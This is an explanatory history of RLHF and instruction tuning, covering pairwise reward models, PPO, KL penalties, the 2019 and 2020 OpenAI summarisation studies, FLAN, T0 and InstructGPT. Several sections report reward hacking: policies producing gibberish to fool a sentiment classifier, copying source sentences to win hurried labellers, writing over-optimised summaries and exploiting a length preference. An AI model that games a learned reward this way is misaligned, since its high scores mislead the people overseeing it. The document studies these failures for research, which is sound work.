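The remedies mostly failed, although a few-shot prompt did raise the largest GPT-3's score on question answering clearly above 50 per cent. Fine-tuning small OPT models on negated instructions raised their scores on those instructions but lowered their scores on ordinary ones. InstructGPT and T0, an instruction-tuned model, also got worse on negated instructions as their size increased. Because models trained to follow instructions had the same trouble, the study is weaker evidence about pretraining than it first appears. It also tests a request for a deliberately wrong answer, which few users want.

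### A misaligned objective or an unused ability

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, attributed the fault to misspecification, a gap between what a designer intends and what the designer implements. It can arise in the data, in the training process, or in how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. Their example of misspecified data was web text, which developers use because it is plentiful, not because it shows what they want a model to write.

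Kenton and colleagues had biases and factual errors in mind, but their point also applies to the frog example. The training text contained instructions in proportions that suited its writers, not proportions a designer had chosen. Filtering does little to change this, because Brown and colleagues filtered their web pages for similarity to higher-quality text, which a well-written list of exercises can also resemble.

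As an example of an unfamiliar situation, Kenton and colleagues cite a user who asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously. The question adapts a linguist's example of a grammatical sentence without meaning, and GPT-3 answered it as if it made sense. Another user found that adding examples of how to handle nonsense questions to the prompt fixed this case and some others, but GPT-3 still gave nonsense answers to many nonsense questions.

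Ouyang and colleagues called the pretraining objective misaligned. That is right about pretraining as a whole, but the loss and the data contribute differently. Radford and colleagues noted that training on a task written out as text uses the same loss as ordinary language modelling, applied to only part of the sequence. In principle, a model that predicts such text perfectly also does the task perfectly. SFT relies on this, because it keeps the loss and changes the documents. Kenton and colleagues' diagnosis is therefore more exact for the frog example. But the loss also has faults that better documents do not remove. Stiennon and colleagues had complained, for instance, that it treats a harmless change of wording like a factual error.

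The other reading is that the models already had the ability and it only needed eliciting. The few-shot results are good evidence for this, since they came from networks that had no further training. GPT-3's success in answering the code question half the time is also good evidence. Ouyang and colleagues warn that some of the other outputs they print, including one in which GPT-3 describes a pumpkin as a magnet strong enough to pull in a cannonball, do not fully reflect how well the model could answer questions, because no prompt had set it up to do so.

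Kenton and colleagues discuss the distinction between a system that is trying to do what a person wants and one that is competent to do it. GPT-3's multiplication error was a failure of competence. Its failures on the writing assignments were not, if it could write the story after a better prompt. But it is also odd to call them failures of intent, and Kenton and colleagues doubted whether the systems of the time had intentions at all. The document account avoids this question because it explains the behavior using only the probabilities of different continuations.

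Both readings can be true of the frog example. Pretraining gave GPT-3 the ability to write the story and also made other continuations more likely. But the readings imply different remedies. If the model already has the full ability, a prompt or a little further training should be enough to make "instruction followed by its answer" the default document. If pretraining has also taught the model to write bad answers within such documents, changing the document will not help. In the invented example, no prompt of this kind can raise the chance of a story above 0.95, and for another task the limit might be 0.3.

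Askell and colleagues expected prompting to run into a limit like this. They thought a prompted model might only imitate some blend of its training text, and so never do better than the people who wrote it. Their main example was honesty. An assistant should be accurate about its own abilities, but a model that imitates helpful people may imply that it can book a flight when it can't, because the people in its training text who offered to book one usually could.

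By the end of 2021, the evidence favoured elicitation for tasks that people often demonstrate in writing, such as answering a factual question or telling a story. It was much weaker for behaviour that the training text rarely demonstrates, such as responding sensibly to nonsense. A user who wanted GPT-3 to carry out a request still had to write the start of a document in which doing so was the likely next step. From 2023, researchers tested more directly how much a base model can do with little or no further training.

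## 2019–2020: rewards learned from human choices

A prompt can only bring out what a language model already does when continuing some kind of document. Researchers at OpenAI were meanwhile changing the model itself, by applying to text the method that Christiano and colleagues had used for games and simulated robots. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the choices of paid labellers. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to one of the paper's tasks, summarising, with larger models and more closely supervised labellers. The two experiments used nearly the same method but had different problems.

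### The pairwise loss

Christiano and colleagues' formula for predicting a choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it has a shorter form:

P(person prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for response A. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average, over all recorded choices, of

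loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

| Score of preferred response minus score of rejected one | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted probability. Pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong therefore change it far more than pairs it already predicts correctly with confidence.

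If 73 of every 100 people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the gap between their rewards is 1, whether A is much better or only slightly better. The gap reflects how consistently people choose a response, not how much they gain from it. A trivial feature that nearly everyone prefers can produce a larger gap than an important one that people disagree about.

Stiennon and colleagues used this loss. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses, because someone who has already read an article can judge two more short summaries with little extra work. The predicted probability that a labeller picks a given response is then the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four rewards.

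An earlier version of their system asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed and they got used to its new output. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by always giving those numbers. Comparisons avoid these problems, though each one carries less information than a careful rating.

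Only the differences between scores affect the loss, so researchers have to choose a zero point and sometimes a scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that those for the reference model's responses had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0, so a summary that scores 1 is predicted to have a 73 per cent chance of beating a human summary with the average score.

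### PPO

To train the policy on these scores, both teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The ordinary policy gradient makes one update from each batch of samples and then needs new ones. Taking many steps on the same batch would save samples, but Schulman and colleagues found that it often changed the policy so much that performance collapsed. PPO takes several steps and limits how much the policy can gain from each batch:

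1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores each one.
2. A value function, which is another learned estimate, predicts the final score from the text so far. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than this prediction.
3. The algorithm goes over the batch several times, making tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.
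4. It stops giving credit for a change once the token's probability has moved about 20 per cent from where it stood at the start of the batch.
5. It discards the batch, and the updated policy writes a new one.

For each token, the quantity that PPO raises is the smaller of

ratio × advantage and clipped ratio × advantage,

where the ratio is the token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the batch, and the clipped ratio is the same number confined to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability beyond 0.36 brings no further gain. If its advantage is negative, lowering it below 0.24 brings none. Taking the smaller quantity matters when a change goes the wrong way. If a good token has fallen to 0.21, the ratio is 0.7, and the formula uses 0.7 and not 0.8, so the pressure to correct the mistake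 remains.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated-robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version that took repeated steps with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, and the version with the 20 per cent limit averaged 0.82.

The limit applies to each batch separately. Twenty batches that each raised a rare token's probability by 20 per cent would make it 38 times as probable, and Ziegler and colleagues trained on thousands of batches. Clipping also doesn't strictly enforce the limit within a batch. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide for programmers, explains that clipping removes the incentive for a large change, but warns that the policy can still move too far. So although PPO makes training steadier, it doesn't keep the policy near the reference model.

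### The penalised reward

A separate term in the reward does that job. Both teams trained the policy to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ ρ(y | x)),

where y is the response, π(y | x) is its probability under the policy, and ρ(y | x) is its probability under the reference model. The average of R is the average score minus β times the KL divergence. Apart from its scale, this is the objective that Jaques and colleagues used for melodies, with β in place of their c.

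Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries. If the policy makes a summary 22,000 times as probable as GPT-2 did, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so the summary loses 1 point, or one standard deviation of the scores of GPT-2's own summaries. They set β to 0.03 for Reddit posts, where a summary with the same ratio would lose only 0.3 points.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to encourage the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of response, and to stop it from producing text too different from what the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style experiments, where labellers chose the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage from a novel. In those experiments, the penalty was therefore part of the definition of the task.

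To see what happens without it, they trained a smaller GPT-2 to raise the score of a sentiment classifier, which had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The model was given passages from novels to continue, and in the printed samples it continued every one with the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97 per cent likely to be positive.

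They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety without comparing the output to GPT-2's. The output was more varied but still gibberish, so the penalty works mainly through its comparison with GPT-2, not by adding variety. This test shows how a learned score can fail, but not how soon a reward model trained on human choices would, because the score came from a classifier trained on reviews.

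The strength of the penalty, β, was hard to set. Runs with the same β but different random starting points could end at quite different distances from GPT-2. In the style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. The best policy for a given β has a known formula, and in the sentiment test they found a significant gap between their trained policies and this optimum. Longer training largely closed the gap.

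### Cheerful continuations and copied summaries

In the style experiments, labellers preferred continuations from the policy trained on 5,000 choices to those from the original GPT-2 for 88 per cent of passages on the cheerful task and 86 per cent on the descriptive one. Policies trained on 20,000 choices did about equally well. On the cheerful task, labellers also preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77 per cent of passages when it was compared with one trained on the sentiment classifier. In one passage, three people walk up to a police counter. The original GPT-2 has them introduce themselves, while the trained policy has the constable beam at them.

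Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used CNN and Daily Mail articles, and Reddit posts whose writers had supplied a "TL;DR" summary. For each dataset, they trained a policy on 60,000 choices, starting from GPT-2 without any SFT on summaries. Three labellers then compared the policy's summary of each text with an alternative, and the majority decided which was better.

| Compared with | Reddit posts: policy preferred | News articles: policy preferred |
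|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after SFT on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 after SFT and then training on human choices | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labellers rated the policy's summaries far above those written by people, but below those of a program that copies the first three sentences. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news. Almost none of the sentences in the human summaries were copied from the text.

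The policy copied the first three words of 28 per cent of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2 per cent of posts that began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". Ziegler and colleagues could not credit the reward model with skipping greetings, because the original GPT-2 also skipped them.

Copying had one advantage, accuracy. The researchers checked samples of 30 summaries themselves. For Reddit posts, 26 of the copying policy's 30 summaries made only statements that the post supported, compared with 8 of the SFT model's. For news, 29 of the copying policy's summaries and 19 of the SFT model's were accurate in this sense. The SFT model wrote in its own words but often swapped names or combined parts of different sentences into false statements.

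The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so a sensible labeller could have preferred copied text because it was true. But this does not explain why labellers rejected the human summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the labellers' choices to working quickly. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, so labellers in a hurry could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

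The agreement figures support this explanation a little. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25 per cent of the time.

| Who chose | Cheerful continuations: same choice | Reddit summaries: same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if the labellers shared a shortcut that the researchers did not use. But the estimates involving researchers have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so the difference could be chance. The task was also hard, since even two researchers who had designed it together disagreed on almost two choices in five.

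The human summaries were not always good either. The writer of one long Reddit post praising a musician summarised it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", so a labeller who preferred three sentences copied from the post was not necessarily being lazy.

Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to test a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it. A high win rate shows that the reward model and the policy match those labellers' choices, even if the choices are poor. ROUGE gave a different ranking, with the SFT model above the copying policy on both datasets. Neither measure could show which model wrote better summaries, so the researchers had to read them.

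### Labelling fresh samples

In the main summarising runs, labellers kept judging new samples from the current policy, which is called online data collection, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. For comparison, they trained a second policy with 60,000 choices between samples only from the original GPT-2. Labellers preferred the online policy's summary for 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles, and the researchers found that the second policy's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

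Fresh labels probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The policy trained on 60,000 choices did worse than one trained on 30,000, beating it on only 40 per cent of Reddit posts, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed to noise. Repeating runs with human labellers was expensive, so they could not measure how much of the difference came from chance variation in training. For the style tasks, fresh labels made no clear difference, perhaps because 5,000 choices were already enough.

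Online collection was meant to keep the reward model accurate on new text, but it also lowered the quality of the labels and made it harder to notice that labellers were rewarding copying. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them. By the time the labelling company identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. The researchers concluded that it would be better to alternate between collecting a large batch of labels and training on it.

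### A bug that reversed two signs

One night, a code change reversed the sign of the reward in a run on the cheerful task. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Because the penalty is part of the reward, its sign was presumably reversed twice and so stayed the same. The policy was therefore trained to minimize the reward model's score while staying close to natural language.

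The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent. Labellers kept rating this text as bad, but because the sign of the reward was reversed, each low rating made the policy more likely to produce it. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

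Ziegler and colleagues remarked that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The KL penalty kept the text fluent but did not change what the score rewarded, so the policy competently pursued the wrong goal. Without the penalty, it would have produced obvious nonsense.

### Better labelling in 2020

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how Stiennon and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch between what researchers wanted and what labellers chose. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so labellers had no financial reason to rush. New labellers practised on examples for which the researchers explained their own choices. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers also answered questions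 in a shared chat room, tracked how often each labeller agreed with them, and dismissed the weakest performers.

On a test set of pairs, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the 2019 ones, which came from four-way choices. But in 2019 labellers had agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with each other, and that was no longer true.

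The rest of the procedure changed too. The policies used GPT-3's architecture with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and they started from models that had already been through SFT on Reddit summaries. The researchers kept only posts whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, which removed many poor summaries. They collected nearly 65,000 comparisons in batches, including more than 8,000 between summaries from policies trained on an earlier reward model. They also gave the value function its own network, because in a shared network its early updates could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. The better results therefore don't come from better labelling alone, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

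Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only had SFT. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70 per cent. Its summaries got full marks for overall quality 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the SFT model of the same size and 23 per cent for the human summaries.

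Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also occurred in the post in the same order. The share was 46 per cent for the larger policy and 49 per cent for the SFT model of its size, so copying does not explain the larger policy's result.

The comparison with SFT was not entirely fair, because the labellers spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries, while the SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written. The researchers could not afford to have the labellers spend as long writing excellent summaries for SFT. The experiment therefore shows that training on human choices worked better than training only on the available examples, but not that collecting choices is a better use of labellers' time than collecting examples. Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning also took as much computation as running one GPU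 for about 320 days.

The 2020 labellers' ratings also cast doubt on part of the 2019 explanation. They too preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human summary, rating the opening 6.23 out of 7 and the summary 5.54. This was partly because the opening was longer, but adjusting for length only lowered its rating to 5.68, still slightly ahead. The researchers looked at 20 articles for which labellers had preferred the opening by at least 3 points. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that the article did not contain. The "summaries" were highlights from the news sites, probably written for people who had already seen the headline.

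So the labellers of 2019 may have had good reason to prefer copied sentences for news. Their preference is harder to defend for Reddit posts. In 2019 they chose a post's opening sentences over the human summary 97 per cent of the time, but the better-trained labellers of 2020 gave low ratings to summaries that merely copied the start of a post.

### When a higher score meant a worse summary

Even with good labels, the reward model had been trained on only a limited range of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far its scores could be trusted by training policies with different values of β, from a strong penalty to a very weak one, and asking labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. They could then compare each policy's actual win rate with the one predicted from the reward model's scores.

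Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and then their preference declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human choices, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

Of the policies whose summaries were printed, the most heavily optimised had reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The two final policies, both trained with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05, stopped at 18 nats for the smaller and 14 for the larger. The penalty subtracted an average of 0.7 points from the larger policy's reward.

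In one post, a 28-year-old wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A moderately optimised policy summarised it clearly, apart from an odd suggestion that living in San Jose might be an obstacle. The over-optimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a profane plea for help. It used the same formula for other posts, writing that a landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing a fridge and that an employee "stubbornly postponees" a replacement.

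These summaries fail differently from the gibberish of 2019. They are ugly, but long, full of detail and still give a rough idea of the post. Several of these qualities were probably common in the summaries labellers preferred, and the policy had exaggerated them far beyond anything labellers had seen.

According to OpenAI, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the top 1 per cent of human summaries. That fits with the reward model being reliable up to the quality of the best summaries in its training data, and not much beyond. But this curve came from an earlier reward model, trained on fewer comparisons than the final one, so it does not show where the final one would have failed.

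PPO was probably not the cause. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, which only selects among the SFT model's summaries, and labellers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality when their average reward-model scores were equal. Lambert regards the problem as inherent in RLHF, because a reward model's score is at best correlated with how useful a model is.

The researchers also used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 summaries, to select for ROUGE and for each of three reward models. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

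ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of pairs written by the SFT models, but on only about 50 per cent of pairs written by the larger human-feedback policy, no better than chance. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers fell too, from about 70 to 62 per cent. Some of that fall must have come from the pairs being harder to judge, since labellers' agreement with each other fell from 71 to 60 per cent.

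### Bad labels and bad extrapolation

The copied summaries of 2019 and the over-optimised ones of 2020 both scored well with the reward model and disappointed the researchers, but for different reasons, which can be distinguished by asking labellers to judge the summaries. Labellers liked the 2019 summaries, so the reward model had predicted their choices correctly and the problem was the choices themselves. In 2020 they disliked the over-optimised summaries, which meant that the reward model had extrapolated wrongly from choices that were mostly sound.

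More choices of the same kind cannot correct a bad instruction or a shortcut, because they only teach the reward model to predict the shortcut more accurately. A KL penalty helps against bad extrapolation, but it does little about either problem if the reference model already does what labellers wrongly reward. The original GPT-2 copied about 8 per cent of the sentences in its news summaries, so the policy could learn to copy without writing anything to which GPT-2 would have assigned a low probability.

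Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Researchers usually measure accuracy by how often the model predicts human choices it was not trained on, and those choices are an incomplete record of what people value. In 2019, a reward model could have scored perfectly on such a test and still rewarded copying.

Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the larger policy's win rate against human summaries fell from about 70 to 65 per cent. Whether the labellers' preference for length was a mistake depends on how much detail a reader wants.

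The reward model then exaggerated labellers' preference for longer summaries and undervalued good cuts. The researchers had people edit summaries to improve them, and asked other people which version was better. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 89.2 per cent of the time, and people did 88.6 per cent of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 66.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for people.

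Other tests found that the reward models sometimes favoured features no labeller had asked for. Most posts in the training data sought advice, often about relationships. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where it made no sense, the smaller model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one about a quarter of the time. But the larger model more often scored a post's title written twice above the title written once, doing so in 42 per cent of cases, against 15 per cent for the smaller model. Both models almost always detected when a summary swapped the roles of the people involved, so they had learned a good deal about meaning as well as these superficial cues.

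In principle, labelling the bad text should correct such errors, which is how Christiano and colleagues had stopped their Pong agents from exploiting the reward model. It may be harder with text, which can go wrong in many more ways. On the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *on learning to summarize*, a commentary on both experiments, one user described trying it with the 2019 code on tunes written in a text notation. The user let the KL divergence run high, labelled the resulting bad tunes, and hoped that the reward model would improve, but the policy just produced slightly different bad tunes. This is one person's recollection, without measurements, but it suggests that a few corrections may only move the policy from one kind of text that the reward model overrates to a similar one.

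## 2021–2022: instruction tuning and InstructGPT

Each policy from 2019 and 2020 did one task, such as summarising, and its reward model only had to score outputs for that task. Getting a model to follow whatever instruction a user typed was a separate problem. In 2021 two groups tried to solve it by instruction tuning, which uses no reward model. OpenAI then combined SFT on instructions with a reward model trained on human choices, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

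### FLAN and T0

Researchers already tested language models on many datasets of questions with known answers. A set of film reviews marked positive or negative contains no instructions, but a template can add one by asking whether the review is positive or negative. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. They then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google base model on a mixture of the resulting examples and called it FLAN.

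A model could do well on these tasks just by learning each one. To test whether FLAN would follow instructions for a type of task it had not been trained on, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type and held out one cluster at a time. One cluster was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For that test, they trained a version of FLAN without the inference or paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar.

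With no worked examples in its prompts, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 also had none, and on 10 when GPT-3 was given examples. FLAN was tested with whichever prompt template did best on a separate set of questions, so the counts slightly favor it.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to a model with only 11 billion parameters, called T0. They collected templates from 36 contributors in eight countries and encouraged them to be inventive. In one template, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. They excluded four types of task from a single model's training and then tested it on them. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of the 11 test datasets.

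GPT-3's published scores came from one prompt per dataset and may overstate what an ordinary user would have got. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on an inference dataset with ten prompts. It scored 58.8 per cent with the published prompt, below the reported 63.5, and its median with the other nine was 53 per cent, close to chance.

### What the instructions contributed

Wei and colleagues tested whether practice on many tasks was enough without instructions. They trained one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labelled only with the name of the task and dataset. Both did much worse than FLAN on new kinds of task. We would expect this from the document account of GPT-3, because training on instructions makes an answer the usual continuation of an instruction.

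The same account explains why instruction tuning did little on tests that ask the model to choose the ending of an unfinished sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which take this form. T0's median score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, even rose from 34 to 58 per cent when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions.

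The two teams got different results with small models. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Sanh and colleagues found gains with a model of only 3 billion parameters, which is evidence against a simple size limit. They proposed two differences that might explain the results, but tested neither. Their base model had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, a form of pretraining that had often worked better, and their templates were more varied. The second explanation fits another difference in the results, that extra templates helped T0 but hardly helped FLAN.

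Neither paper shows that the models understood instructions as a person would, and Sanh and colleagues declined to say why prompts help. Jang and colleagues later found that larger versions of T0, like other models they tested, did worse on negated instructions. T0's main tests were also easier than ordinary use, because T0 didn't have to write its own answers and the researchers took whichever listed answer it gave the highest probability.

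### InstructGPT's three steps

Public datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can score. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Because an advertisement or a bedtime story has no single correct version, the researchers turned to people's choices between outputs.

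The researchers also needed realistic instructions. Contractors wrote enough to train a first model, which OpenAI released in January 2021. Customers typed instructions into it on a test page, and the researchers collected up to about 200 from each customer for the next round. They never used the same customer's instructions for both training and testing.

The full procedure has three steps:

1. About 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers used them for SFT. Labellers had also written most of these prompts.
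2. Labellers ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. Starting from a model that had been through SFT, PPO trained the policy to raise the reward model's score on about 31,000 customer prompts. This step used no new human labels.

In the first step, the researchers trained the model on the answers 16 times. After one pass it was overfitting, meaning that its loss on unseen answers had stopped improving. But human ratings kept rising with further passes, so even within SFT, next-token loss was a poor guide to which model people would like.

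In the second step, each labeller ranked between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K × (K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers first shuffled all the pairs together, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates. They then processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged the pairwise loss over them. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, since the network scored each response only once.

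The same 6-billion-parameter reward model was used to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and using one would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

The third step used the penalised reward R(x, y) from the summarising work, with a model that had been through SFT as the reference model. β was 0.02, so a response had to become 50 nats more probable than under the reference model to lose one point. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx, which is what they normally mean by InstructGPT, the policy maximises

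average of R(x, y) over customer prompts + γ × average of log π(text) over pretraining text.

The second term is ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data, with γ set to 27.8. For every response the policy wrote, the researchers added eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time. Paulus and colleagues had also kept a next-word loss during reinforcement learning, but they applied it to the same summaries their model was learning to write, whereas the extra text here was unrelated to the customers' requests.

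### What each step added

Labellers rated GPT-3 lowest when it received only the user's request. It did better with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, better again after SFT, and best after reinforcement learning. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to its rivals of the same size by these margins:

| InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
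| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data | 79% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on labellers' answers | 73% |

Prompting and SFT look about equally good in this table, but labellers rated the SFT model higher overall, so a win rate against one opponent is only a rough measure of quality.

The FLAN and T0 versions were no better than GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. The SFT model did better after training on about 13,000 prompts, while each of the other two had trained on nearly 900,000 examples. All three used the same loss, so the advantage came from the examples, which were much closer to what customers wanted. The test prompts came from those customers, so the models might have ranked differently on exam-style questions.

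Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model was more useful mainly because its responses addressed what the user had asked. GPT-3 still did better on SQuADv2, a test of answering questions about a passage, where it scored 64 out of 100 without examples and the small model scored 45.

Reinforcement learning improved greatly on SFT, but as in the summarising study, the comparison was not entirely fair. Reinforcement learning also used rankings for 33,000 prompts. These affected the SFT baseline only indirectly, through the reward model that helped to choose its final version.

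Nor was reinforcement learning better on every measure. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made up information 41 per cent of the time and InstructGPT 21 per cent. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, includes the SFT model in the comparison:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
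|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The announcement gives InstructGPT's rate of made-up content as 17 per cent instead of 21, without explaining the difference. By either figure, all of the improvement over GPT-3 came from SFT, and reinforcement learning then undid part of it. On TruthfulQA, however, only reinforcement learning helped.

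One possible reason is that labellers' answers to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, and a model that imitates short answers has less room to invent things. The instructions to labellers may also have played a part. Labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different preference from the one the researchers later tested, and a fuller answer with an invented detail could have earned a higher score in training. As far as the published results show, neither explanation has been tested on these models. If the second is right, the fault was in the reward itself and not in how well the policy maximized it.

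### Losses on other tasks

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts alone made the models worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes from training a model to do what people want. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. The last two columns show reinforcement learning without and with the pretraining term.

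| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

These losses in performance are not surprising, because training changes weights that the network uses for every task, and the reward did not depend on whether the model could still translate French. The pretraining term trained the policy to keep predicting all kinds of text, which reversed most of the losses without much effect on labellers' preferences.

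The repair was less complete than the table suggests. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. Most of that loss came with SFT, and the pretraining term did not undo it. Some of the loss may be due to the format of the answers. DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with a short expected answer, so a correct reply in a full sentence loses points, and examples in the prompt show the model how brief to be.

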